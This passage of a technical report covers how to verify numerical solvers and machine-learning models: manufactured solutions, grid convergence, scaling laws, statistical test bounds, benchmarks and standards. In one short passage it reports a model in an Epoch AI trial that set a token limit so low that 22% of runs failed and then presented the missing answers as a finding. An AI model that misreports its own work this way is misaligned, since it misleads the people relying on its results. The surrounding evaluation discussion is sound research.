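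Salari and Knupp write in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It generally misses mistakes that only make the program slow or prone to crashing. It covers only the options switched on during the test, and each option that changes the equations needs a new source term. Shock waves are harder to test because the theory assumes smooth solutions.

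The method is now also useful for checking programs used as training examples for language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) describes such checks on a collection of equation solvers. For Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through porous material, the observed order was 2.00.

### Richardson extrapolation

In a real simulation the exact answer is unknown, but results from three grids are enough to estimate both the order and the error. Suppose a program gives 1.0400, 1.0100 and 1.0025 on grids whose spacing halves each time. The successive differences are 0.0300 and 0.0075. Their ratio is 4, which is 2², so the observed order is 2. If the error keeps shrinking at this rate, the limit is

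1.0025 + (1.0025 − 1.0100)/(2² − 1) = 1.0000.

This is Richardson extrapolation. Lewis Fry Richardson used it in the early twentieth century to improve his hand-calculated estimates of the stresses in a masonry dam.

On its own, the difference between the results on two grids is a poor estimate of the error. In an example from Roy, the results differ by 5%. The estimated error is 0.71% if the method is third-order and the spacing is halved, but 9.1% if the method is first-order and the spacing is reduced by a factor of 1.5.

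The grid convergence index, which Patrick Roache proposed in 1994 in an article called *Perspective*, takes the order and the refinement into account and adds a safety factor *F*:

GCI = *F* |*f*₁ − *f*₂| / (|*f*₁| (*r*ᵖ − 1)),

where *f*₁ is the result on the finest grid and *f*₂ the next. With *F* = 1.25, the example gives 1.25 × 0.0075/(1.0025 × 3), or about 0.31%. The resulting band runs from 0.9994 to 1.0056 and includes the extrapolated limit. Roache recommends 1.25 when three grids confirm the expected order, and 3 when there are only two grids and the order is an assumption. A factor of 1 would give only about 50% confidence, according to Roy, because the true answer is as likely to lie beyond the extrapolated limit as short of it.

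The index can be far too small if the grids are too coarse for the theory to apply. Suppose the finest result had been 1.0090 instead of 1.0025. The differences would be 0.0300 and 0.0010, the observed order 4.9, and the index only 0.004%. An order of 4.9 from a second-order method is a warning sign, but the formula gives a narrower band when the observed order is higher. Xing and Stern, in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, list such unreasonably small uncertainties as one of the index's two deficiencies and propose different safety factors.

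A popular check does not catch this problem. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, calculates the index for both pairs of grids and divides the coarser pair's value by *r*ᵖ times the finer pair's. It treats a ratio close to 1 as evidence that the grids are fine enough, and its worked example gives 1.002. But if *p* comes from the same three results, the ratio always simplifies to *f*₁/*f*₂, apart from rounding, so it is close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close together. In the example with order 4.9, it is 0.999. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one is a better check, and adding a fourth grid is better still.

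### Learned models have no known rate

Jakeman and colleagues try to carry code verification and solution verification over to scientific machine learning. Five of their 16 recommendations bear on this:

| Number | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 5 | Test the code on simple problems with manufactured answers |
| 6 | Test the accuracy of solutions on realistic benchmarks |
| 12 | Measure how results depend on random seeds and training settings |
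| 14 | Test the software and make results reproducible |
| 15 | Compare the model with alternatives, including conventional solvers, and count all costs |

Most neural networks have no known convergence rate, so developers have nothing to compare an observed rate with. There is also no settled way to enlarge a network as the data grow, and different choices of width and depth give different error curves. When the error levels off, a simulation engineer would suspect a bug, but a neural network developer often can't tell whether there is a bug or training has got stuck.

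Theory does supply convergence rates for some models, including polynomial approximations, Gaussian processes and some methods for learning operators. For other models, Jakeman and colleagues recommend running convergence tests anyway and reporting the results. If the error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of training examples, as in random sampling, reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data, so the developer may decide to change the model instead.

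They also suggest a close counterpart to manufactured solutions. The developer gives a network random weights, uses it to generate training data, and trains a second network of the same design on that data. The second network can match the first exactly, so a large error on fresh data can't be due to the limits of the design. It could still be due to a bug, too little data or a stalled optimisation. Repeating the training with other samples and random seeds helps to separate these causes, but it doesn't give an expected convergence rate to check against, such as order 2.

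Researchers are making some progress on the theory. Besides the convergence proof mentioned earlier, Makridakis derives rates for some problems from how well the networks can approximate the solution, though his analysis does not cover how gradient descent reaches a minimum. He also shows that the computed loss can bound the error of an approximate minimiser. This is a residual-based bound like those in the previous section.

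### Scaling laws

Developers of large language models do have something that resembles a convergence rate. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as the model and its training data grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of actual training runs. The constant *e* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Richardson extrapolation rests on a formula of the same shape, a limit plus a term that shrinks as a power of the grid spacing.

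The exponents, however, are estimated from the runs themselves. Suppose a fault in the training program lowers α from 0.30 to 0.25. Halving the term *a*/*N*^α then takes 16 times as many parameters instead of 10. This would waste a great deal of computing, but the points could still lie on a smooth curve, and no theorem gives a correct value to compare with 0.25. A scaling law can reveal a fault that appears partway through the series of runs, because a large run would then depart from the curve fitted to the smaller ones, but it can't reveal a fault that all the runs share.

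Scaling laws work best for the loss during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers use them to plan larger runs. Predicting a model's performance on a particular task is much harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that in only 39% of cases did task performance closely follow a linear trend after a suitable transformation. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow, so a curve fitted to small models would predict the wrong trend.

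Even an accurate scaling law predicts only an average, the pretraining loss, which is a poor guide to the error in any one answer. A grid convergence study, by contrast, can estimate the error in the particular quantity an engineer needs, such as the drag on a wing. Testing code by its rate of convergence also requires a theoretical rate to compare with the observed one, and a scaling law can supply only the observed rate.

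### Weak baselines for learned solvers

Without a theoretical rate, developers of learned solvers for differential equations rely heavily on comparisons with conventional programs. These comparisons are often unfair. The literature search in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 2 possibly did, and 14 made a fair comparison.

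They applied two rules: the comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be an efficient one for the problem. The order of accuracy shows why the first rule matters. If a second-order method for a two-dimensional flow uses a grid ten times coarser in each direction, it has a hundredth as many cells. If the time step can also be ten times longer, the program runs 1,000 times faster, but its error grows by a factor of 100. A developer who compared the two runs without accounting for accuracy could report a 1,000-fold speedup without having changed the method.

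McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines. In seven of them, the conventional method outperformed the learned one. The most cited article introduced the Fourier neural operator (FNO), a network that operates partly on the frequency components of its input. The FNO's reported advantage of up to 1,000 times shrank to 7 times. Another article had reported a 12-fold speed-up, but its method was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger baseline.

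They also found signs that researchers leave out negative results. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for differential equations, 220 of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results mentioned only positive ones. The search for fluid-flow articles ended in April 2023 and excluded physics-informed networks because conventional solvers were already known to be faster at this kind of problem. The 79% therefore doesn't describe the whole field or current practice.

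Some later work makes better comparisons. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) compares its neural solvers with conventional simulations on coarse grids. After 80 steps, the best network had an error of 0.316, compared with 0.0101 for a simulation on a 64 by 64 grid. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still uses learned solvers to show how weak baselines and incomplete accounting of computing resources lead to exaggerated claims. It also warns against comparing a network specialised for one equation with a general-purpose library, which gives up some speed to handle many problems.

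Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, also count the time needed to generate the data and train the network. In one application from the original FNO article, the network took 0.005 seconds per solution and the conventional solver took 2.2 seconds, making the network 440 times faster. But preparing the network took about 12 hours, so it saved no time until it had replaced nearly 20,000 conventional solutions. The application needed 30,000 solutions, which took about 12 hours with the network, including preparation, and 18 hours without it, so the network made the whole application about 1.5 times faster.

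Huang and colleagues also trained their own FNOs on Darcy flow. With 1,000 training solutions, a network broke even after about 30,000 uses on a 64 by 64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. Refining the grid made the network slower but no more accurate, because its error depended on the training data. The conventional solver could match that accuracy on a coarse grid.

Choosing a different benchmark can also change which model performs best. FNO beat U-Net, a common image-processing design, on all 11 tasks in one published collection but on only 20% of the tasks in another. When Huang and colleagues reran a different learned solver with its original code, its mean squared errors on every non-trivial case were 1.8 to 40 times as large as reported, but their own version of the FNO experiment had smaller errors than the original.

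Comparisons can be unfair to networks too. Koehler and Thuerey (2025) show in *Neural Emulator Superiority* that a network can sometimes be more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. In one case they fitted a formula with two adjustable coefficients to a solver's output for waves of a single length. On some shorter waves, the formula was closer to the exact solution than the solver was, because its simple form produced smaller errors there. They found similar effects with full neural networks, though only for some equations, starting conditions and time spans. A test that uses the training solver's output as the reference would count such an improvement as an error, so the reference should come from a more accurate solver.

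## What tests on samples can establish

The usual evidence that a learned model works is its score on examples that its developers kept out of training. The test estimates the model's true error rate, and statistics can bound the error in that estimate if the examples are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive.

### Error bounds for a test score

Suppose a model has a true error rate *p* and gets a share *q* of *n* independent test cases wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far apart the two can be:

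probability that |*q* − *p*| ≥ ε is at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

To estimate the error rate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, we set ε = 0.01 and the right side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05. This gives *n* = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 cases, whatever the model's size or design. The inequality requires that the cases come independently from the same distribution as future inputs, and that nobody used them to build or choose the model.

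The calculation is simpler when a model makes no errors on the test. If its true error rate is *p*, it gets all *n* cases right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester who sees no errors in *n* cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Independent cases needed |
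|---|---|
| Error rate known within 1 percentage point | 18,400 |
| Error rate known within 0.1 percentage points | 1.84 million |
| Error rate below 1%, no failures seen | 300 |
| Error rate below one in a million, no failures seen | 3 million |

Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for error rates near 50%, where test scores vary most. For a model that is wrong about 2% of the time, roughly 750 test cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point.

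### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to fail far less often than that. Regulators want catastrophic failures in civil aircraft to occur less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

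Running many copies of a system at once shortens a test, but not enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Their test would run until three failures had occurred, which is enough to distinguish such a system from one that fails ten times as often. With 10,000 copies running, the test would take 342 years on average.

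Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help either, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model to one program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. According to the model, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where lengthening the average time between failures 3.6-fold took nearly 12 times as much testing in total.

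Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. Their answer is that the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Establishing a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours takes a billion failure-free hours of observation. Claiming more requires starting with strong beliefs about the system, which are hard to justify. For example, if a development method has succeeded on all ten of its earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next.

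Neural networks have one advantage here, because the number of inputs tested matters more than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing at a tenth of a second per input. A classifier that handles 1,000 images a second could process three billion in 35 days. But each image must be an independent sample from real use, and someone has to know the right answer for it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct.

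Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any universal limit, since the amount of feasible testing varies from system to system. They also suggest paying more attention to the probability that a program has no faults. Proofs bear directly on that probability. If a network verifier rules out every violation of a specification, there is no need to estimate how often violations occur, provided that the verifier is right and the specification is the one that matters.

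### Monte Carlo integration

Numerical analysts accept probabilistic error bars too. Monte Carlo integration estimates the average of a function by evaluating it at random points. E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, give the expected squared error as the function's variance divided by the number of points, however many input variables there are. A grid with ten points in each direction needs ten billion points for ten variables.

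When both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the two-ReLU network *y* from earlier sections has an average output of exactly 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.62. Testing it on 10,000 random inputs therefore estimates the average with a typical error of 0.006.

A test score is the same calculation applied to a function that equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, but the two uses differ in who controls the inputs. The numerical analyst chooses the distribution and generates the points from it. *Randomized Algorithms for Scientific Computing (RASC)* (Buluç, Kolda and colleagues, 2021) recommends wider use of random methods on this basis, but only of those with probabilistic guarantees. Randomized smoothing also samples from a chosen distribution, because the program generates the noise itself. For a deployed model, nobody controls the distribution of inputs,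 and often nobody can describe it.

### Shifted data, reused test sets and adversaries

If 0.1% of the test images show night scenes and a classifier gets all of them wrong, these errors add only 0.1 percentage points to its measured error rate. If a fifth of the images in use are night scenes, the same failure adds 20 points. A larger test set with the same proportion of night scenes would not reveal this increase. If no kind of input is more than *M* times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most *M* times the rate under test conditions, but finding *M* requires data from the place where the model will run.

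Such shifts can be large even when the task stays the same. In WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, a standard network learned to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new images from those hospitals and 70.3% on images from a hospital not included in its training data.

Reusing a test set also weakens the bound. If developers compare 1,000 models and want every score to be within one percentage point of its true value, the number of cases needed rises from 18,400 for one model to about 53,000. That figure assumes they chose all the models before testing any of them. If they look at each score before designing the next model, as researchers normally do, the scores can become misleading faster.

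In 2019 Recht and colleagues tested how much years of reusing ImageNet's test images had inflated reported accuracy. They collected new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, which suggests that reuse had done little harm. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a subtle bias in how Recht's team had selected the new images. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, so the unintended shift in the data had mattered more than reuse. Reuse can still be a problem in other fields. Kaulen and colleagues found that choosing settings on the test set had inflated results in certified training.

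The average error rate is largely irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs. A model that fails on one input in a million has a 74% chance of passing 300,000 random tests without a failure, but an attacker needs to find only one bad input and can then use it repeatedly. Attacks at 8/255, for example, cut the accuracy of De Palma's teacher network nearly in half. Tests that include attacks are more informative, but they cover only the attacks that someone has tried.

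### PAC-Bayes bounds

The training error alone cannot supply an error bound, so it cannot replace a separate test set. A polynomial of high degree can pass exactly through evenly spaced points on a smooth curve and still swing far away from the curve between them. E and colleagues use this example, known as the Runge phenomenon, to explain why the Monte Carlo formula does not apply to training data. The formula holds for a function chosen before the points, whereas training chooses the function to fit them.

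One way around this is to bound the gap between training error and true error for every function that training could have produced. The bound may be too loose to be useful. If the functions are restricted only by a limit on their slope, the largest gap shrinks like *n*^(−1/*d*) for *n* samples and *d* inputs, so with 10 inputs, halving the gap takes 1,024 times as much data.

PAC-Bayes bounds charge a trained model only for how far training has moved it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before looking at the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution *P* over possible weights. Training produces another distribution, *Q*, and the network draws its weights from *Q* whenever it makes a prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

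true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / 2*n*],

where KL(*Q*‖*P*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much *Q* differs from *P*. With 55,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.9 percentage points if training changes nothing and 21 points if the divergence is 5,000. The bound assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future inputs, so it offers no protection against shifted data.

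For most neural networks the divergence is so large that the bound exceeds 100%. Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that careful optimisation could avoid this. Their network had about 470,000 weights and learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Its error rate on test images was 3.4%, and the bound was 16.1%. Lotfi and colleagues later obtained a related bound for a small language model by compressing it. The model was guaranteed to pick the wrong next token at most about 96% of the time, compared with 99.998% for random guessing from its vocabulary. These results help to explain why large networks work on new data. A held-out test measures error much more precisely, since by Hoeffding's inequality 10,000 test images determine the error rate to within 1.4 percentage points.

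### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a model's single label with a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%.

The developer sets aside 999 labelled examples and gives each a score for how badly the model did on it, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the true label. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the program returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

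If the new example comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true label. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 examples is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the model, and a poor model still reaches 90% by returning large sets.

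A predictor is therefore more useful when its sets are smaller. Angelopoulos and colleagues reported in 2020 that their method, applied to the established image classifier ResNet-152, reached 90% coverage on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with sets of about two labels on average, compared with about ten for an earlier method.

The 90% is an average over all inputs. If four fifths of them are easy and their sets contain the right label 99% of the time, the figure for the difficult fifth can be as low as 54%. A doctor can't assume that the 90% applies to an unusual patient. The threshold also depends on which 999 examples the developer used, so the long-run share for a given threshold typically lies between 88% and 92%. The guarantee no longer holds if the data shift. Some later versions adjust the threshold after each mistake or success and keep the long-run share close to 90% without assuming exchangeability,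 but they work only if the right answer is available soon after each prediction.

### Tests without a known right answer

All these methods need labelled examples. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, checks relations between answers instead. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3. Tian and colleagues (2018) tested a driving network this way by adding effects such as rain and fog to pictures of roads and checking that the steering angle stayed about the same. They found thousands of cases in which it did not.

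Local robustness is a relation of this kind. A verifier proves it for every change within a given distance. A metamorphic test covers only a selection of changes, but it can include realistic ones, such as fog, that are hard to specify mathematically. As with robustness, a useless program, such as one that always returns 0 for the sine, can pass the test.

Testers also want to know when they have tested enough. Software engineers often measure how many lines of a program their tests have run, since tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed an equivalent for networks called neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input has activated. This is a weak measure. In the network *y*, the single input (1, 0) activates both ReLUs and achieves full coverage, but it exercises only one of the four sign patterns. Neuron coverage also gives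 testers no reason to look for faults that appear only when a unit is off, such as the one in Bollig's faulty maximum network.

Experiments have also been unfavourable to neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated tests designed to increase it and found that they exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and produced a more lopsided mix of predictions.

Behavioural test suites check for abilities a model should have. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, organises tests of language software by ability, such as handling negation. Some cases have a known answer, others check that an irrelevant change (a different person's name, say) does not affect the output, and others check that a change moves the output in the right direction. A team that had already extensively tested its commercial program for judging the tone of reviews still found new bugs with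 CheckList. Passing every case is harder to interpret, because people wrote the cases instead of sampling them from use. The rule of three therefore does not apply, and 300 passes without a failure do not establish an error rate below 1%.

### Benchmarks for language models

Most tests of language models use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks. Few benchmarks are random samples from a larger population. An error bar can show how much a score might change with other questions of the same kind, but not whether the benchmark has validity, meaning that its questions measure what they are supposed to, such as "reasoning" or "safety".

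Reviews of benchmarks' validity have been critical. In 2025 Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the articles presenting them used statistical tests to compare models. The research group Epoch AI now publishes reviews of individual benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a batch from October 2026, Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because they came with too little information.

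Error bars are becoming more common, though people disagree about how to calculate them. A 2024 article from Anthropic, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on large samples. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk by a statistician, calls this approach correct but "very myopic", because regression models that statisticians have used for half a century handle the problem more generally. A report from the US standards agency NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), similarly recommends models that separate the difficulty of the questions from the randomness of the answers. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, describes a trial on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

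One of the report's criticisms, as Future Ethics summarises it, is that evaluators confuse accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy on similar questions in general. Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each, always gives the same answer to the same question, and gets 80% right. Its accuracy on these questions is exactly 80%, but its accuracy on similar questions is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way, because there are only 200 independent cases. An evaluator who treated all 2,000 answers as independent would report only 1.8 points. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a statistical framework, HiBayES, for data with this layered structure, and warns that conventional methods can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

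Official guidance is recent and limited in scope. NIST invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results, how to build new evaluations, or how to test models against attackers or as agents that carry out long tasks.

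Reuse is a bigger problem for language models than it was for ImageNet, because benchmark questions can end up in the text a model learns from. NIST has responded with a testing programme that keeps its data secret. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that it started with image analysis. Epoch AI checked for the problem by testing models on a video game from nearly a decade ago and then on its sequel, released in 2026, about which they would know less. The leading models still did reasonably well on the sequel.

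Other evaluators test AI agents on paid work instead of questions. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, and human judges decide whether an agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, which correspond to 38, 20 and 15 projects. The best agent at the benchmark's launch scored 2.5%. If the projects were a random sample, the true rate for Fable 5 could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%, and a lead of five projects would be weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5.

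Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged that the two leading models' output met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. They still count this as failure because every piece of work would have needed revision. One model ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying.

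A second round, in November 2026, compared newer versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found them 17 percentage points apart on the graded work, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. None of the six models in the comparison met the standard for employees.

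A user who had relied on the index would have expected no difference. The gap is also uncertain, because the October round had 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, 11 tasks determine the average difference only to within about 17 points. More tasks would narrow this range, but people have to grade each one by hand. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

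## What existing standards ask of machine learning

Developers often need a proof, an error estimate or a test score to satisfy a regulator, a customer or an auditor. As of December 2026, none of the main standards and rules for machine learning specifies how accurate or robust a model must be. Several require developers to set their own targets and show that the model meets them. A few call for a bound on the error, and almost none mention rounding.

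The documents also differ in legal force. The European Union's AI Act and several American state laws are binding. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The two bodies also publish technical specifications, which need less agreement than a full standard, and technical reports, which only provide information. In all of these documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission.

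### Formal evidence

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 24029-2, is a published international standard about proving that networks are robust. According to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The standard defines four properties:

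| Property | Question | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same across a set of inputs? | Shall state the inputs, the outputs and the property expected |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary? | Shall state the inputs and the thresholds to check |
| Relevance | Do the inputs that matter most come in the expected order? | Should state the inputs and the expected result, or a way to judge it |
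| Reachability | Can the system get into a given state after many steps? | A model of the environment and the states to reach or avoid |

Local robustness is a stability property, and the requirement that the two-ReLU network's output vary by no more than 2.5 over its square of inputs is a sensitivity property. ISO/IEC 24029-2 therefore requires a specification, but the developer chooses the numbers, so a threshold of 250 would meet the same clause as 2.5.

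The standard is stricter about comparisons. Anyone who uses stability to compare two networks must use the same task, set of inputs and objective for both. A supplier whose network is certified for colour changes of 2/255 cannot use that result to claim it is better than a rival's network certified for 8/255.

The methods it lists include SMT and mixed-integer solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking, which explores the states a system can enter. It also mentions CROWN by name. An analysis can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The clauses defining the four properties don't specify what share of a model's inputs needs a proof.

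Parts of the standard are optimistic or out of date. It describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network, despite problems of scale, and describes successful ways to verify networks with binary values. In 2026, however, no competition tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are mostly binary. The standard also appears to contain a mistake. It defines sensitivity as how much the output varies when the inputs change, but adds in a note that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the input change is informative.

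The definition of a "bounded domain" comes close to addressing computer arithmetic, because it requires the domain to contain a finite number of objects, such as all images with *n* pixels and 8 bits per colour, of which there are at most 256³ⁿ. The square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1 contains infinitely many points if the inputs are real numbers, but finitely many if they are floating-point numbers. A verifier's result can depend on this difference. But the definitions, the four properties and the clause headings do not mention floating-point arithmetic, so a developer could apparently meet these criteria with a proof about the formula alone.

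The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for maintenance crews on the ground. Their April 2023 research report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), recommends no particular method or tool. According to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins engineer, the project checked stability, robustness and monotonicity (whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a reading changes), and used statistical methods to check data quality.

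EASA concluded in 2023 that the tools needed further development to handle larger models. The 2026 results on Collins's competition benchmark showed that the tools have since improved enough for this particular use. In the benchmark's robustness questions, between 2 and 16 inputs can change by 5 to 40%, according to Ladner and colleagues. Floating-point arithmetic does not appear in EASA's summary of ForMuLA or in the ISO/IEC criteria.

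### Evidence from tests

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, published in November 2025 as technical specification 42119-2, explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, the general standards for testing software, to AI systems. Testers first identify the risks in a system and in its development and maintenance, then choose practices and techniques suited to those risks.

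The 2025 specification covers much the same ground as ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report. That report discussed the difficulty of testing a program when nobody knows the right answer, and described metamorphic testing and measures such as neuron coverage. As a technical report, it contained no requirements. The specification has requirements for how to plan and carry out tests, but two companies could both follow it and release models with very different error rates if they judged the risks differently.

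A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), deals with verification more directly. It reached the formal approval stage on February 6, 2026. Its scope includes formal methods, simulation and evaluation, both for AI components and for their interaction with the rest of the system. The abstract describes the contents as approaches and guidance, so the document will probably not set a pass mark either.

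In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, to measure its performance under conditions similar to those of its deployment, and to document how far the results generalise. The second request is useful, given how much a change of hospital reduced the accuracy of the tumour classifiers discussed above. But the organisation decides what to measure and what result is good enough. NIST's later draft on benchmarks and its report on statistical models give more detail on how to measure, but also leave the acceptable error rate to the user.

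### Aircraft

Aviation has gone further than most industries, partly because its older software rules fit neural networks so badly. Engineers who certify ordinary avionics software trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. Cofer explains that neither method works for neural networks, because a layer, a weight or a line of code does not correspond to any particular requirement, and full test coverage is as easy to reach, and as uninformative, as neuron coverage.

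SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for European aviation, have had a joint committee working on a machine learning standard since 2019. The standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is still a draft. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target of December 31, 2026, with supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

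The same page says that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for a trained network with fixed weights, because its outputs for the same input vary only through the order of the additions or deliberate random sampling.

An early outline of the standard, which Cofer presented in 2023, shows what evidence the committee had in mind. Developers first define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is supposed to work, and show that their data represent it. They then look for unintended behaviour in the trained model in three places:

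| Term in the outline | Inputs to examine |
|---|---|
| Generalisation | New inputs between the training examples |
| Stability | Small disturbances around the training examples |
| Robustness | Inputs near the edge of the operational design domain |

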